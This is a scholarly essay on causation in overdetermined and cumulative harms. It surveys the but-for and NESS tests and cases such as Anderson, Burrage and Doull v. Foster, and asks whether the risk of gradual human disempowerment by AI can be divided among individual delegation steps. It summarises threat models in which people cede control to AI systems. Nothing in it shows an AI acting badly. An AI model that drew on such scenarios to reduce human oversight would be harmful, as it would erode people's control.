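# Causation in Overdetermined Cumulative Harms, and Whether AI Disempowerment Risk Can Be Divided Among Single Steps

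## Harms that no single step seems to cause

A harm is overdetermined when it had more causes than it needed, so that removing any one of them would have left it unchanged. A harm is cumulative when it builds up from many contributions, as smog does from the exhaust of a city's cars. Smog on a bad day is usually both, because no single car was necessary or sufficient to produce it.

Harms of this kind are awkward for courts and moral philosophers because the usual way to find out whether someone caused a harm is to ask whether it would have happened without them. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both criminal law and tort, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. When a million drivers contribute to a city's smog, the smog would have occurred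 even if any one of them had not driven, so the test implies that none of them caused it.

Some recent writing on AI describes a catastrophe with the same structure. Without anyone seizing power, firms, ministries and private people pass decisions to AI systems one at a time, for ordinary reasons, until they can no longer take those decisions back. A delegation step is any identifiable transfer of a decision or function from people to an AI system. If the whole process has some probability of ending badly, a bank or hospital about to take a delegation step may want to know how much of that probability is due to that step.

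### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental gains in AI, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated plan by the machines. They think economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to run. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, governments rely on taxes from their citizens' work, and armies and police forces consist of people who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues give this dependence more weight than the deliberate steering, and they add that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

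AI that can replace human labour and judgement weakens the dependence, and the deliberate steering weakens with it. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a voice. The paper compares such a government to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar rents and can be less responsive to their residents. Damage in one system spreads to the others, since a company enriched by automation can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which clears the way for more automation. Remedies can also shift the problem, because if the state supports people who have lost their work, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. At the end of the process people are disempowered, which the paper defines as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and it predicts that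 this condition would be effectively irreversible.

According to this argument, the loss doesn't require a transformative advance in AI. It could come from the combined effect of many smaller shifts as individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. The argument also relies on competition. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up, states face the same pressure from rival states, and those that hold out are eventually replaced by those that don't. A bank that declines to automate its lending decisions may therefore only lose customers to a bank that has automated them.

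All of this is a forecast based on incentives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance it would meet.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An earlier paper, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could pose an existential risk, meaning the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events. The standard example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make more paperclips. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe is by its nature "the decisive moment of human history".

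Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. On this account, no single AI application poses an immediate existential threat, and a modest trigger causes collapse only when society is already fragile.

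Her worked scenario is less persuasive on that last point than the general statement. It is set in 2040, in a world already weakened by manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights. The trigger is a simultaneous cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which is not a modest disturbance. A reader could fairly say that the attack was the decisive event and the earlier troubles only made its effects worse.

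Kasirzadeh's account ends in a collapse, so someone looking for the step that caused the harm can at least identify a last event, even if most of the explanation lies elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues' account needs no collapse. Output could grow and elections could continue while human influence declined, and no date would stand out. In both accounts, no single transfer of authority settles the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, similarly describes gradual loss of control as involving many agents and non-linear effects, with no one agent behind a single defining event.

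### Necessary, sufficient, and more than enough

We can say exactly what is odd about these cases using two terms from logic, "necessary" and "sufficient". A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of necessary conditions for human life, though neither is sufficient.

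Whether an act is necessary or sufficient depends on its surroundings as much as on the act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) shows this with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If the wood is dry enough that either alone would start a fire, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

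The dry forest is the simplest kind of overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and each is sufficient alone. Philosophers have found such cases surprisingly hard to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that David Lewis, whose 1973 theory explains causes as events that make a difference, held that these cases are poor tests of a theory because they prompt no clear judgement. Courts still have to decide them, and Anglo-American courts hold both wrongdoers liable when each did enough to produce the harm.

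In preemption, one cause produces an outcome and prevents a backup cause from producing it. Someone sets alarms for 7:00 and 7:05, wakes to the first, and switches off the second. The first alarm caused her to wake, although the second would have woken her if the first had failed. A few seconds can separate preemption from two simultaneous sufficient causes. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Alice and Cynthia both shoot Ben, and if the bullets strike together, it seems wrong to say that neither shot killed him. If Cynthia fires a few seconds earlier and Ben is dead before Alice's bullet arrives, Cynthia's shot alone is the cause. The difference affects liability, because courts do not hold people liable for a harm when their act was preempted.

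When contributions accumulate past a threshold, each one may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a committee of eleven elects a chair by simple majority, 11–0, when six votes would have been enough. No member's vote was necessary, since the chair would still have won 10–1, and none was sufficient, since one vote can't elect a chair. In the dry forest, by contrast, the match alone could have burned everything down. Legal writers discuss a small version of the threshold structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "mixed", in which any two of three factors would have produced the harm. They also recognise a lopsided version, in which one large factor is sufficient and several small ones are neither necessary nor sufficient. Courts consistently hold whoever was behind the large factor liable, but they disagree about the small ones. AI may well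 produce lopsided cases too, since delegation steps vary in size from handing over the approval of invoices to handing over the command of an army.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, combines a threshold with preemption. A single step may make no difference because enough others have already occurred, as with the eleventh vote, or because a rival would otherwise take it, as with the 7:05 alarm. Either can make a step seem harmless, but they need different remedies. A ban that binds every firm would stop the rival but would not address the surplus of steps already taken.

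### Four questions

Arguments about harms like these tend to run four questions together:

1. Is this step a cause of the harm?
2. How much of a cause is it?
3. Who should pay for the harm, or answer for it?
4. How much risk does the step carry before anything has happened?

On Halpern's definition, causation is all or nothing, so every member who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the count was 11–0 or 6–5. Most people would still say that each of those voters contributed more to a 6–5 victory than to an 11–0 one. Deciding whether something is a cause therefore doesn't settle how much it contributed.

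Someone can also cause a harm without being to blame for it. Halpern imagines a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death and may have full responsibility for it in Halpern's technical sense, but the doctor may not deserve blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern adds that a court may care more about what the doctor should have known. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. Only one marksman caused the death, but Halpern assigns each of the ten a degree of blame of one tenth, because his definition of blame depends on what each man could expect when he fired.

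When courts divide liability among several defendants, they deliberately weigh both the strength of each one's causal connection to the harm and the degree of fault. A defendant's 30% share of the damages therefore need not measure how much of the harm that defendant caused. This matters for anyone who uses court percentages as a model for dividing AI risk.

When an organisation decides whether to take a step, it faces the question about future risk, which is a question about probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave "an additional 50% chance" to humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. That is one man's judgement about the combined effect of everyone's actions. How much of that probability belongs to a single delegation step is a further question, and the firing squad is a misleading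 guide to the answer. Before the order to fire, each of the ten marksmen has a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot. Those chances add up to one because exactly one rifle is loaded, but no such rule makes the shares of delegation steps add up to the total risk.

### Twenty sign-offs

An invented example lets us ask all four questions about the same facts. An organisation has twenty points at which a person must sign off on an action, such as making a payment, hiring an employee, giving a supplier a contract or releasing a software change. It hands these sign-offs to AI systems. As long as it has handed over thirteen or fewer, the people who still sign off can take the others back. Once it has handed over fourteen, they cannot, and nobody outside the organisation can do it for them. The organisation hands over all twenty.

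It has therefore handed over six more sign-offs than it takes to lose control. If it had kept any one sign-off in human hands, it would still have handed over nineteen and lost control. Keeping any six would not have been enough either, so it would have had to keep at least seven.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, treats accumulated delegation as one possible route. It counts such delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover does not qualify, so the definition excludes an organisation that could hire twenty people next year and have them sign off on decisions again.

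The example is much simpler than the cases that Kulveit and colleagues or Kasirzadeh have in mind. All twenty sign-offs count equally, whereas real ones would differ enormously in weight. The example isolates the surplus by leaving out any competitor that would take a step the organisation refuses. The threshold is also sharp, and everyone can state it. But Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such thresholds among the open research questions, Kasirzadeh treats evaluating them as beyond the scope of her paper, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, so influence can shrink gradually.

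The order of the handovers is also unspecified, and it can change the analysis. If all twenty systems go live on the same morning, every sign-off has the same relation to the loss of control, like the eleven votes. If the organisation hands over one system a month, it loses control in the fourteenth month. The last six handovers come too late to contribute to the loss, so they look more like Alice's bullet, which arrives when Ben is already dead.

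## The but-for test and where it fails

The standard American statement of the but-for test is section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of injury law that judges often follow. Under section 26, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". A defendant's conduct can meet this test even if something else was also necessary for the harm. A court must then decide separately whether the harm was among the foreseeable risks of the conduct, a question lawyers have traditionally called proximate cause.

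Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a philosophical definition on a similar idea. He ranks possible worlds by how closely they resemble ours. One event depends causally on another if, in the closest worlds where the other does not happen, it does not happen either. A court using section 26 would apply only this test, but Lewis also counts an event as a cause if a chain leads from it to the effect and each link depends on the one before, even if the effect would have happened anyway. He does not try to single out one event as "the" cause, so the oxygen in a forest causes a fire as much as the match does.

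In ordinary disputes the test works well, because people can usually judge what would have happened otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who died the next day after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The Court reversed the conviction on that charge.

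Justice Scalia's opinion uses a baseball game to explain the ordinary meaning of "results from". If the leadoff batter hits a home run and his team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, but nobody would if the team won 5–2. Each of the organisation's twenty handovers is like the home run in the 5–2 game.

The government had warned that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. It wanted the Court to count a drug as a cause if the drug contributed to a combined effect that was a but-for cause of death. The justices replied that nobody could say how large the contribution would have to be, and asked whether making death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%. Still, the Court was interpreting a criminal statute, where doubt favours the defendant, and it expressly left open the case of two attackers who inflict fatal wounds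 at the same moment. *Burrage* is therefore much stronger authority on the meaning of "results from" than on the nature of causation.

### Merged fires and a second gunman

The best-known failure of the test comes from *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1920. Jacob Anderson claimed that sparks from a railway engine had started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, when large fires swept the region and his property burned. The railway replied that fires of unknown origin would have destroyed the property anyway, and it asked the court to apply a rule from a Wisconsin case that would have cleared it on those facts.

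Suppose that the bog fire merged with the other fires and that either alone would have burned everything. The property would have been destroyed without the bog fire, and also without the other fires, so on the but-for test neither caused the loss. The Minnesota court rejected this result and upheld Anderson's verdict of $2,162.83. It reasoned that if two railways had each set one of the fires, both would have been liable, so it would be odd to excuse a railway because nobody knew who had set the other fire.

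The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. A Minnesota statute made railways liable for fires from their engines without proof of negligence. The court doubted that the evidence raised the question, although it thought the railway would have been liable even without the statute. Anderson had also originally claimed something different, a case of preemption in which the bog fire burned his property shortly before a great fire reached it.

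Preemption also defeats the but-for test. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, describes a gunman who kills his target while a second waits in the dark, ready to shoot if the first does not. The target would have died without the first gunman's shot, yet that shot obviously killed him. Lewis's chains of dependence can handle some versions of this story. If the second gunman leaves as soon as he hears the shot, then once the bullet is in the air, the death depends on its flight, which depends on the first gunman having pulled the trigger.

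The chain breaks if the backup is still on its way when the harm occurs. When Cynthia's bullet kills Ben a few seconds before Alice's arrives, Ben would have died even if Cynthia's bullet had vanished in flight, so his death doesn't depend on any link in her chain. The great fire in Anderson's account was a backup of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically. Andreas and Guenther (2022), who defend a rival account, argue that even sophisticated theories of this type handle preemption only by going wrong elsewhere, for example where an act merely switches the route to an outcome.

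Unlike two gunmen who each fire a fatal shot, or two fires that could each destroy a house, none of the twenty handovers is enough on its own to make the organisation lose control. If all twenty systems go live on the same morning, no handover counts as a cause under the but-for test, although the organisation would have kept control if it had made none of them.

### Describing the harm more finely

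One way to rescue the test is to describe the outcome more exactly. In a footnote, Lewis gives the example of Socrates. If Socrates had fled Athens and been eaten by a lion, he would still have died, but his actual death would not have occurred. Similarly, a bog fire that arrived twenty minutes before the great fire would be a but-for cause of the destruction at that time, by those flames. Philosophers call an event fragile if a small change in its timing or manner would make it a different event.

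This helps when the organisation hands over one system a month. If it drops the third handover and keeps to its schedule for the rest, it loses control in month fifteen instead of month fourteen. The same is true of each of the first fourteen handovers, so each is a but-for cause of the loss in month fourteen, while the last six are not. That is a sensible result, but each of the fourteen only brought the loss forward by one month, and these one-month effects do not add up to a permanent loss of control. Dropping six of the fourteen handovers would postpone the loss to month twenty, and dropping a seventh would prevent it.

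If all twenty systems go live together, dating the harm more exactly does not make each handover a but-for cause. Each would count as a cause if the harm were described as a loss of control with twenty systems in place rather than nineteen, but only because that description already includes every handover.

Describing the harm in fine detail also makes too many things count as causes. A fire crew that holds back the flames for an hour changes when the property burns, so it becomes a cause of the destruction it was trying to prevent. An official who delays the third handover and everything after it by a week would likewise become a cause of the organisation's loss of control. The philosopher Neil McDonnell tries to revive what he calls the "much-maligned" fragility response by making context determine which variations still count as the same event. This may describe how people talk about causes,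 but the parties to a lawsuit would argue over which variations count. The railway would say that the loss was the destruction of the property that day, while Anderson would say that it was the destruction of the property at that particular minute.

### Removing the whole group

Another way to save the test is to apply it to all the contributions at once. *Prosser and Keeton on Torts* proposed that when several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause of an event, but the test would clear each of them individually, the conduct of each is a cause. Both fires then count as causes of Anderson's loss, and all twenty handovers count as causes of the loss of control. The treatise admitted in 1984 that no court had approved the rule. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a government proposal that it described as functionally identical to the rule.

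The rule gives the wrong result when there is a backup. Suppose one gunman kills the target while a second waits to fire if the first fails. The target would have lived if neither had been there, but removing either one alone would not have saved him. The rule therefore counts the second gunman as a cause of the death, even though he never fired.

A but-for test applied to groups also needs a way to decide who belongs in the group. Suppose a picnicker dropped a cigarette that burned one square metre of grass on the day of the two fires. Anderson's property would survive if we removed both fires and the cigarette, but not if we removed only one of the three, so the picnicker would count as a cause. We can exclude him by admitting only groups in which leaving any member out of the removal would let the harm occur. The two fires form such a group, but the fires and the cigarette together do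 not, because removing the fires alone would save the property.

The organisation keeps control only if at least seven sign-offs stay in human hands, so any seven handovers form a group with no spare members. There are 77,520 such groups, and each handover belongs to 27,132 of them, so the refined rule counts all twenty as causes. When the handovers happen monthly, the rule still counts the twentieth, even though the organisation had lost control six months earlier. This is because keeping the twentieth sign-off and any six of the first fourteen would have preserved control, while keeping only those six would have delayed the loss until month twenty.

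A group of seven sign-offs at least lies within one organisation. In gradual disempowerment, the group could include firms, their customers, their rivals, and governments that chose not to intervene. Removing one bank's decision to automate lending changes little because its competitors carry on, but removing the decisions of every bank in the country may change the outcome, which would make every bank a cause. The answer depends on which group we choose, and the rule's only guidance is that the conduct must be closely enough "related to" the event.

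### Keeping the test

A third response is to keep the but-for test and accept its odd results. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, comes close to this position. He thinks the test is the best available and that the law should hold people liable only for harm that would not have occurred without their wrongdoing. He treats pollution, asbestos and similar problems as "corner" cases, which courts can often handle by asking whether the defendants acted together or at the same time. If a court ever needs a weaker standard, he wants strict criteria for using it.

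Even if we accept the test's result, the law can still punish wrongdoers for their conduct without proof of what it caused. Burrage faced up to 20 years for selling heroin, whether or not it killed Banka. A regulator could likewise forbid an organisation to hand over a sign-off without proving that this particular handover would make the organisation lose control.

Under the but-for test, adding contributions can clear everyone of causing the harm. If the organisation hands over exactly fourteen sign-offs, the minimum that causes the loss, each handover is a but-for cause, but if it hands over a fifteenth on the same morning, none of them is. An organisation worried about blame would therefore do better to hand over more than the minimum, which is a strong reason not to use the test by itself for harms of this kind.

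### Doull v. Foster

For much of the twentieth century, American courts tried to avoid these results by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. In *Anderson*, the trial judge had told the jury to ask whether the bog fire was a "material or substantial element". Weigand traces the phrase to an article by the law professor Jeremiah Smith, who was writing about proximate cause and did not object to the but-for test. The first two Restatements of Torts then used "substantial factor" both for merged fires and as a general requirement in negligence cases, most of which still required but-for causation.

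The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court tried to end the confusion in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). Laura Doull saw a nurse practitioner three times in the spring of 2011 about shortness of breath, which the nurse attributed to asthma and allergies. In May a hospital found blood clots in her lungs, and she died of complications in 2015. A defence expert testified that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference, and the jury found that the nurse had negligently missed the clots but that this had not caused the harm. The family appealed, arguing that because there were several possible causes, the judge should have asked the jury whether the negligence was a substantial contributing factor.

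The court upheld the verdict and adopted the but-for test for most negligence cases, including those with several alleged causes, because a harm can have any number of but-for causes. The court thought the "substantial factor" test could be too strict, since it might excuse someone whose contribution was small but necessary. It also thought the test could be too lenient, since jurors might punish serious negligence without asking whether it made any difference. The court left open which test applies to asbestos and other toxic exposure cases. For merged fires, it replaced the old wording with an instruction based on two campfires that join and destroy a hunting lodge.

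Justice Lowy, joined by one colleague, agreed with the outcome but thought the court was fixing a confusion that did not exist in Massachusetts. He worried that the but-for test leads jurors to speculate about "what if" and helps defendants who blame someone absent from the trial. He also pointed out that the ruling, which was meant to simplify the law, contained four separate instructions.

Weigand represented the defendants in *Doull*, and the court largely did what his article had called for. The main academic alternative comes from law professor Richard Wright, whom the court lists among the critics of "substantial factor". Weigand and Wright agree that the phrase is a poor test, but Wright would also replace the but-for test. In 1985 he proposed that a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Weigand objects to a related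 idea in the Third Restatement, causal sets, because it could make people liable for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

The twenty handovers are conduct of that kind. The *Doull* exception doesn't cover them, because it requires each competing cause to be sufficient on its own, and no single handover is. A jury following *Doull* would have to apply the ordinary but-for test and find that none of the twenty caused the loss of control.

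## The test of a necessary element in a sufficient set

The test that Wright proposed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) would lead a jury to the opposite finding. Lawyers call it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a group of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the outcome, and the group would not have been enough without it. The condition need not have been necessary for the outcome, because another group may also have been enough.

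### From Hume to Wright

*Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001) traces the idea to David Hume, who argued that nobody perceives a causal force in objects or events. When we say that a spark caused a fire, we rely on a general law, learned from experience, about the conditions under which fires start. John Stuart Mill added that different sets of conditions may each be enough for the same result, sometimes on the same occasion.

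The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré built a test from these ideas in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. According to Wright, they assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the competing cause. Their version therefore covers two merged fires but not a river that dozens of factories pollute together. They also excluded some conditions that fit the test, because ordinary speakers would not call them causes. For example, a driver's earlier speeding did not count if it only brought the car to the scene of an accident at the wrong moment. They dropped that exclusion in their second edition, after the philosopher J.L. Mackie criticised it.

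Mackie had published a similar idea, the INUS condition, in 1965. INUS stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. His example is a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was insufficient because it could not have burned the house by itself. It was a necessary part of a larger set of conditions, which might include wood near the wiring and the lack of a sprinkler, because the rest of the set would not have started a fire without it. The whole set was sufficient but unnecessary, since the house could have burned down in some other way. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, point out that Mackie's analysis excludes causes of overdetermined outcomes, while Wright's includes them.

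### Applying the test

Under Wright's test, a court looks for a set of conditions that all actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm. The court may leave other defendants' conduct out of this set. It then removes the conduct of the defendant in question. If the remaining conditions are not sufficient for the harm, that conduct was a cause.

In the case of the merged fires, one sufficient set contains the bog fire, oxygen, dry fuel and the absence of a downpour, but not the other fire. Without the bog fire, the remaining conditions would not have been sufficient to destroy Anderson's property, so the bog fire was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire. The test also excludes irrelevant facts. Wright imagines that the person who lit a fire was wearing a pink ribbon in her hair. We can add the ribbon to a sufficient set, but the set is still sufficient without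 it, so the ribbon was not a cause.

The test is most useful when no contribution was enough alone. Suppose that five units of sewage make a creek unusable and that seven mills discharge one unit each. Any mill's discharge and those of four others form a sufficient set. Without that mill, the set has only four of the five units needed, so the mill is a cause. Each mill belongs to 15 of the 21 such sets, although belonging to one would be enough to make it a cause. The two discharges outside the set do not change this result, because they added to the pollution and did not stop the other five from having their effect.

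A New York court reached this result in 1904 in *Warren v. Parkhurst*. Twenty-six mill owners had discharged waste into a creek, and the stench made a downstream owner's land useless. The court thought each discharge "merely nominal" but held all the mill owners responsible: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

All twenty of the organisation's handovers pass the test if they happen on the same morning. Any fourteen are enough to lose control and thirteen are not, so each handover is a necessary element of every set of fourteen that contains it. There are 38,760 such sets, and each handover belongs to 27,132 of them. If the organisation hands over more than the minimum, no single handover is a cause under the but-for test, but under this test the extra handovers are causes along with the rest.

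Cases with unequal contributions are more difficult. Suppose that an injury requires at least fourteen units of effluent and that two factories discharge fifteen and thirteen. The larger discharge was necessary and sufficient for the injury. The smaller was neither, but Wright counts it as a cause by including only one unit of the larger discharge in the set. That unit and the second factory's thirteen are together enough to cause the injury, while the one unit alone is not. He denies that this is a trick, because a factory that discharged fifteen units did discharge at least one.

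Halpern thinks the answer should depend on what the first factory could have done. If it could have discharged any amount, we can consider a smaller discharge, and the second factory is a cause. If it had only a switch that released fifteen units or none, the second factory is not a cause, because there would have been too much effluent with the switch on and too little to do harm with it off, whatever the second factory did. Suppose the organisation hands over fifteen sign-offs in one contract and five more separately. If the contract was all or nothing, then on Halpern's view it alone caused the loss of control. If the organisation could have signed for any number, the five separate handovers were causes too.

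### Causal sets in the courts

The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* includes a version of Wright's idea. Section 27 covers multiple acts that would each have been a but-for cause without the others, as in the case of the two fires. Comment f extends this to acts that were insufficient alone but belonged to one of several sufficient "causal sets". The American Law Institute's example is three people who lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. Any two could have pushed it over, so nobody's push was necessary or sufficient, but each of the three is a factual cause. The comment also covers lopsided cases, where a person whose conduct was necessary to one sufficient set is still a cause even if someone else's conduct was sufficient alone. A jury that followed comment f would find that each of the twenty handovers caused the loss of control.

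The UK Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). The financial regulator brought the case for the benefit of businesses that had lost income during the Covid-19 restrictions. Some of their insurance policies covered losses from a disease within a stated distance of the premises, such as 25 miles. The insurers argued that the local cases had not caused the losses, because the government would have imposed the same national restrictions even if nobody within that distance had caught Covid.

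The court rejected this argument. The government had responded to the cases in the country as a whole, and the court held that every case that had occurred by the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it. The judges imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it absurd to say that nobody had caused the bus's destruction.

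An infection in May could not have caused a restriction that began in March, so the date matters, as it does when the organisation hands over one sign-off a month. The court was interpreting insurance policies to decide which losses the insurers had promised to cover, so its decision does not settle who should pay for harms in general.

It is unclear how widely judges accept the test. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, argues that Scottish courts should consider it, but he found general indifference to it in Scotland and no sign that American courts were using it, despite its prominence among American academics. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they become aware of it, though he is its leading advocate.

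### Trifling contributions

Wright intends his test to include very small contributions. In 2001 he drafted a replacement for the Restatement's rules that would count as a cause anything that played a part in how an injury actually came about, "no matter how minimal". Suppose someone empties a cup of dishwater into the creek while the seven mills discharge their waste. We can construct a set containing the dishwater and just enough of the waste that the two together reach the harmful amount, but the waste alone does not. The dishwater is then a necessary element of a sufficient set, so the person with the cup is as much a cause as any mill.

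Under section 36 of the Restatement, if an actor's negligent conduct made only a trivial contribution to a causal set under section 27, the harm is outside the scope of that actor's liability. This is a rule about liability, so the dishwater remains a factual cause. The exemption applies only when the outcome was overdetermined, so if the creek would have stayed usable without the dishwater, the person who poured it cannot rely on section 36.

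Section 36 gives no percentage below which a contribution is trivial, and the justices in *Burrage* could not find one either when they asked how much a drug must contribute to a death. Courts in asbestos cases have had to develop rules about how much exposure is enough. Section 36 would probably not excuse the organisation, since each handover made up a twentieth of the total. But in an economy where ten thousand firms each make one equal contribution, section 36, read literally, might excuse every firm, leaving nobody liable for a harm they all caused.

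Failures to act make the list of causes even longer. Fumerton and Kress describe a collision that occurs because a railway switchman does not pull a switch. Nobody was monitoring the switchman, so a sufficient set for the collision has to include the fact that your brother was not monitoring him and the fact that Bill Gates was not. They do not think this defeats the test, because lawyers never had good reason to expect factual causation to narrow the field very much. Other rules, such as those about negligence and proximate cause, do most of the narrowing. Applied to gradual disempowerment, the test should likewise count as causes every delegation step that was part of a sufficient set and every regulator, shareholder and voter who could have stopped the process but did not.

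### What "sufficient" means

Halpern's main complaint is that Wright's test, though it sounds precise, does not define "sufficient". He discusses an example in which Claire poisons a cup of tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot caused her death. But drinking poisoned tea also seems sufficient for death, and drinking ordinary tea does not, so Claire's poisoning appears to pass the test too.

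Wright replies that the poisoning was part of a sufficient set only if Pamela was still alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern agrees that this fact matters, but he does not see how the word "sufficient" requires it. If Pamela drank the tea, she would be dead whether the poison or something else had killed her. He also wonders where such additions would end, since the set might also have to rule out that Pamela was immune to the poison or that someone had given her an antidote.

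Fumerton and Kress find the same problem in another of Wright's examples. Two bridges collapse and block a river, and a ship bound for port has to stop at the first. Wright says that only the first collapse caused the delay, because the ship never reached the second bridge. But the second collapse, the ship's position below that bridge and the lack of another route are together enough to keep the ship from arriving, and the second collapse is a necessary element of that set.

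They blame this on two meanings of "sufficient". One fact is *lawfully* sufficient for another if the second follows from the first together with the laws of nature. That can be true even if the first fact does not cause the second. We can work out the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the flagpole's height. Wright needs *causal* sufficiency, in which the conditions bring about the outcome.

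Without that requirement, wearing a blue shirt can count as a cause of a house fire. If N stands for the real causes of the fire, the statement "either the owner was not wearing a blue shirt, or N was present" is true but does not guarantee a fire. Together with the fact that the owner was wearing a blue shirt, it implies that N was present and that the house burned. The shirt is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress can block this result by excluding sets with a sufficient condition hidden in one of their parts, but that does not help with the bridges.

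Wright can exclude the second bridge by insisting on causal sufficiency, but then he is using the idea of causation to define causation. Fumerton and Kress think this risks a vicious circle. According to West, Wright later answered that experiments can show which way causation runs, because changing the height of a flagpole changes its shadow but not the other way round. The legal scholar S. Steel responded that experimenters need some idea of what is causally sufficient before they can apply such a test. West agrees with the critics on the philosophy but thinks courts can choose a workable meaning of "cause" without solving a problem that philosophers have been unable to solve.

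The circularity matters less than the wrong answers the test gives when we read "sufficient" loosely. Suppose the organisation hands over one sign-off a month and loses control in month fourteen. The twentieth handover and any thirteen earlier ones are lawfully sufficient for the organisation to be out of control at the end of month twenty. On that reading, the test counts the twentieth handover as a cause of a condition that had already existed for six months.

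Fumerton and Kress also object that the test works only if causes guarantee their effects. In their example, Jones plants a bomb in your house that will explode when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years, but it decays after five minutes. Nothing made the explosion certain when Jones planted the bomb, so planting it was not part of a sufficient set, although he plainly caused the damage. The but-for test gives the right answer, but it also fails if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

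Halpern's models suggest a reply, because they keep the equations deterministic and put the uncertain factors into background variables. We could then treat the decay as one more condition that actually occurred, and planting the bomb would be a necessary element of a set that includes the decay. The same approach would work for delegation steps that merely make a loss of control more likely, but only once we know how the uncertain factors turned out.

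### Beckers's version

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives "sufficient" an exact meaning by writing Wright's test in structural equations, the kind of model that Halpern uses. Each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others, and Beckers interprets it as a causal law that works in only one direction. For the organisation, let H₁ to H₂₀ stand for the handovers, each with the value 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and let L stand for the loss of control. Then:

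L = 1 if H₁ + H₂ + … + H₂₀ ≥ 14, and L = 0 otherwise.

A group of actual values is sufficient for an outcome if the equation gives that outcome whatever values the other variables take. Thirteen handovers are not sufficient, because the other seven variables could all be 0, but fourteen are. Each handover is a *direct* cause of the loss because adding it to thirteen others makes an insufficient group sufficient. Beckers also counts indirect causes, which lead to the outcome through a chain of direct ones.

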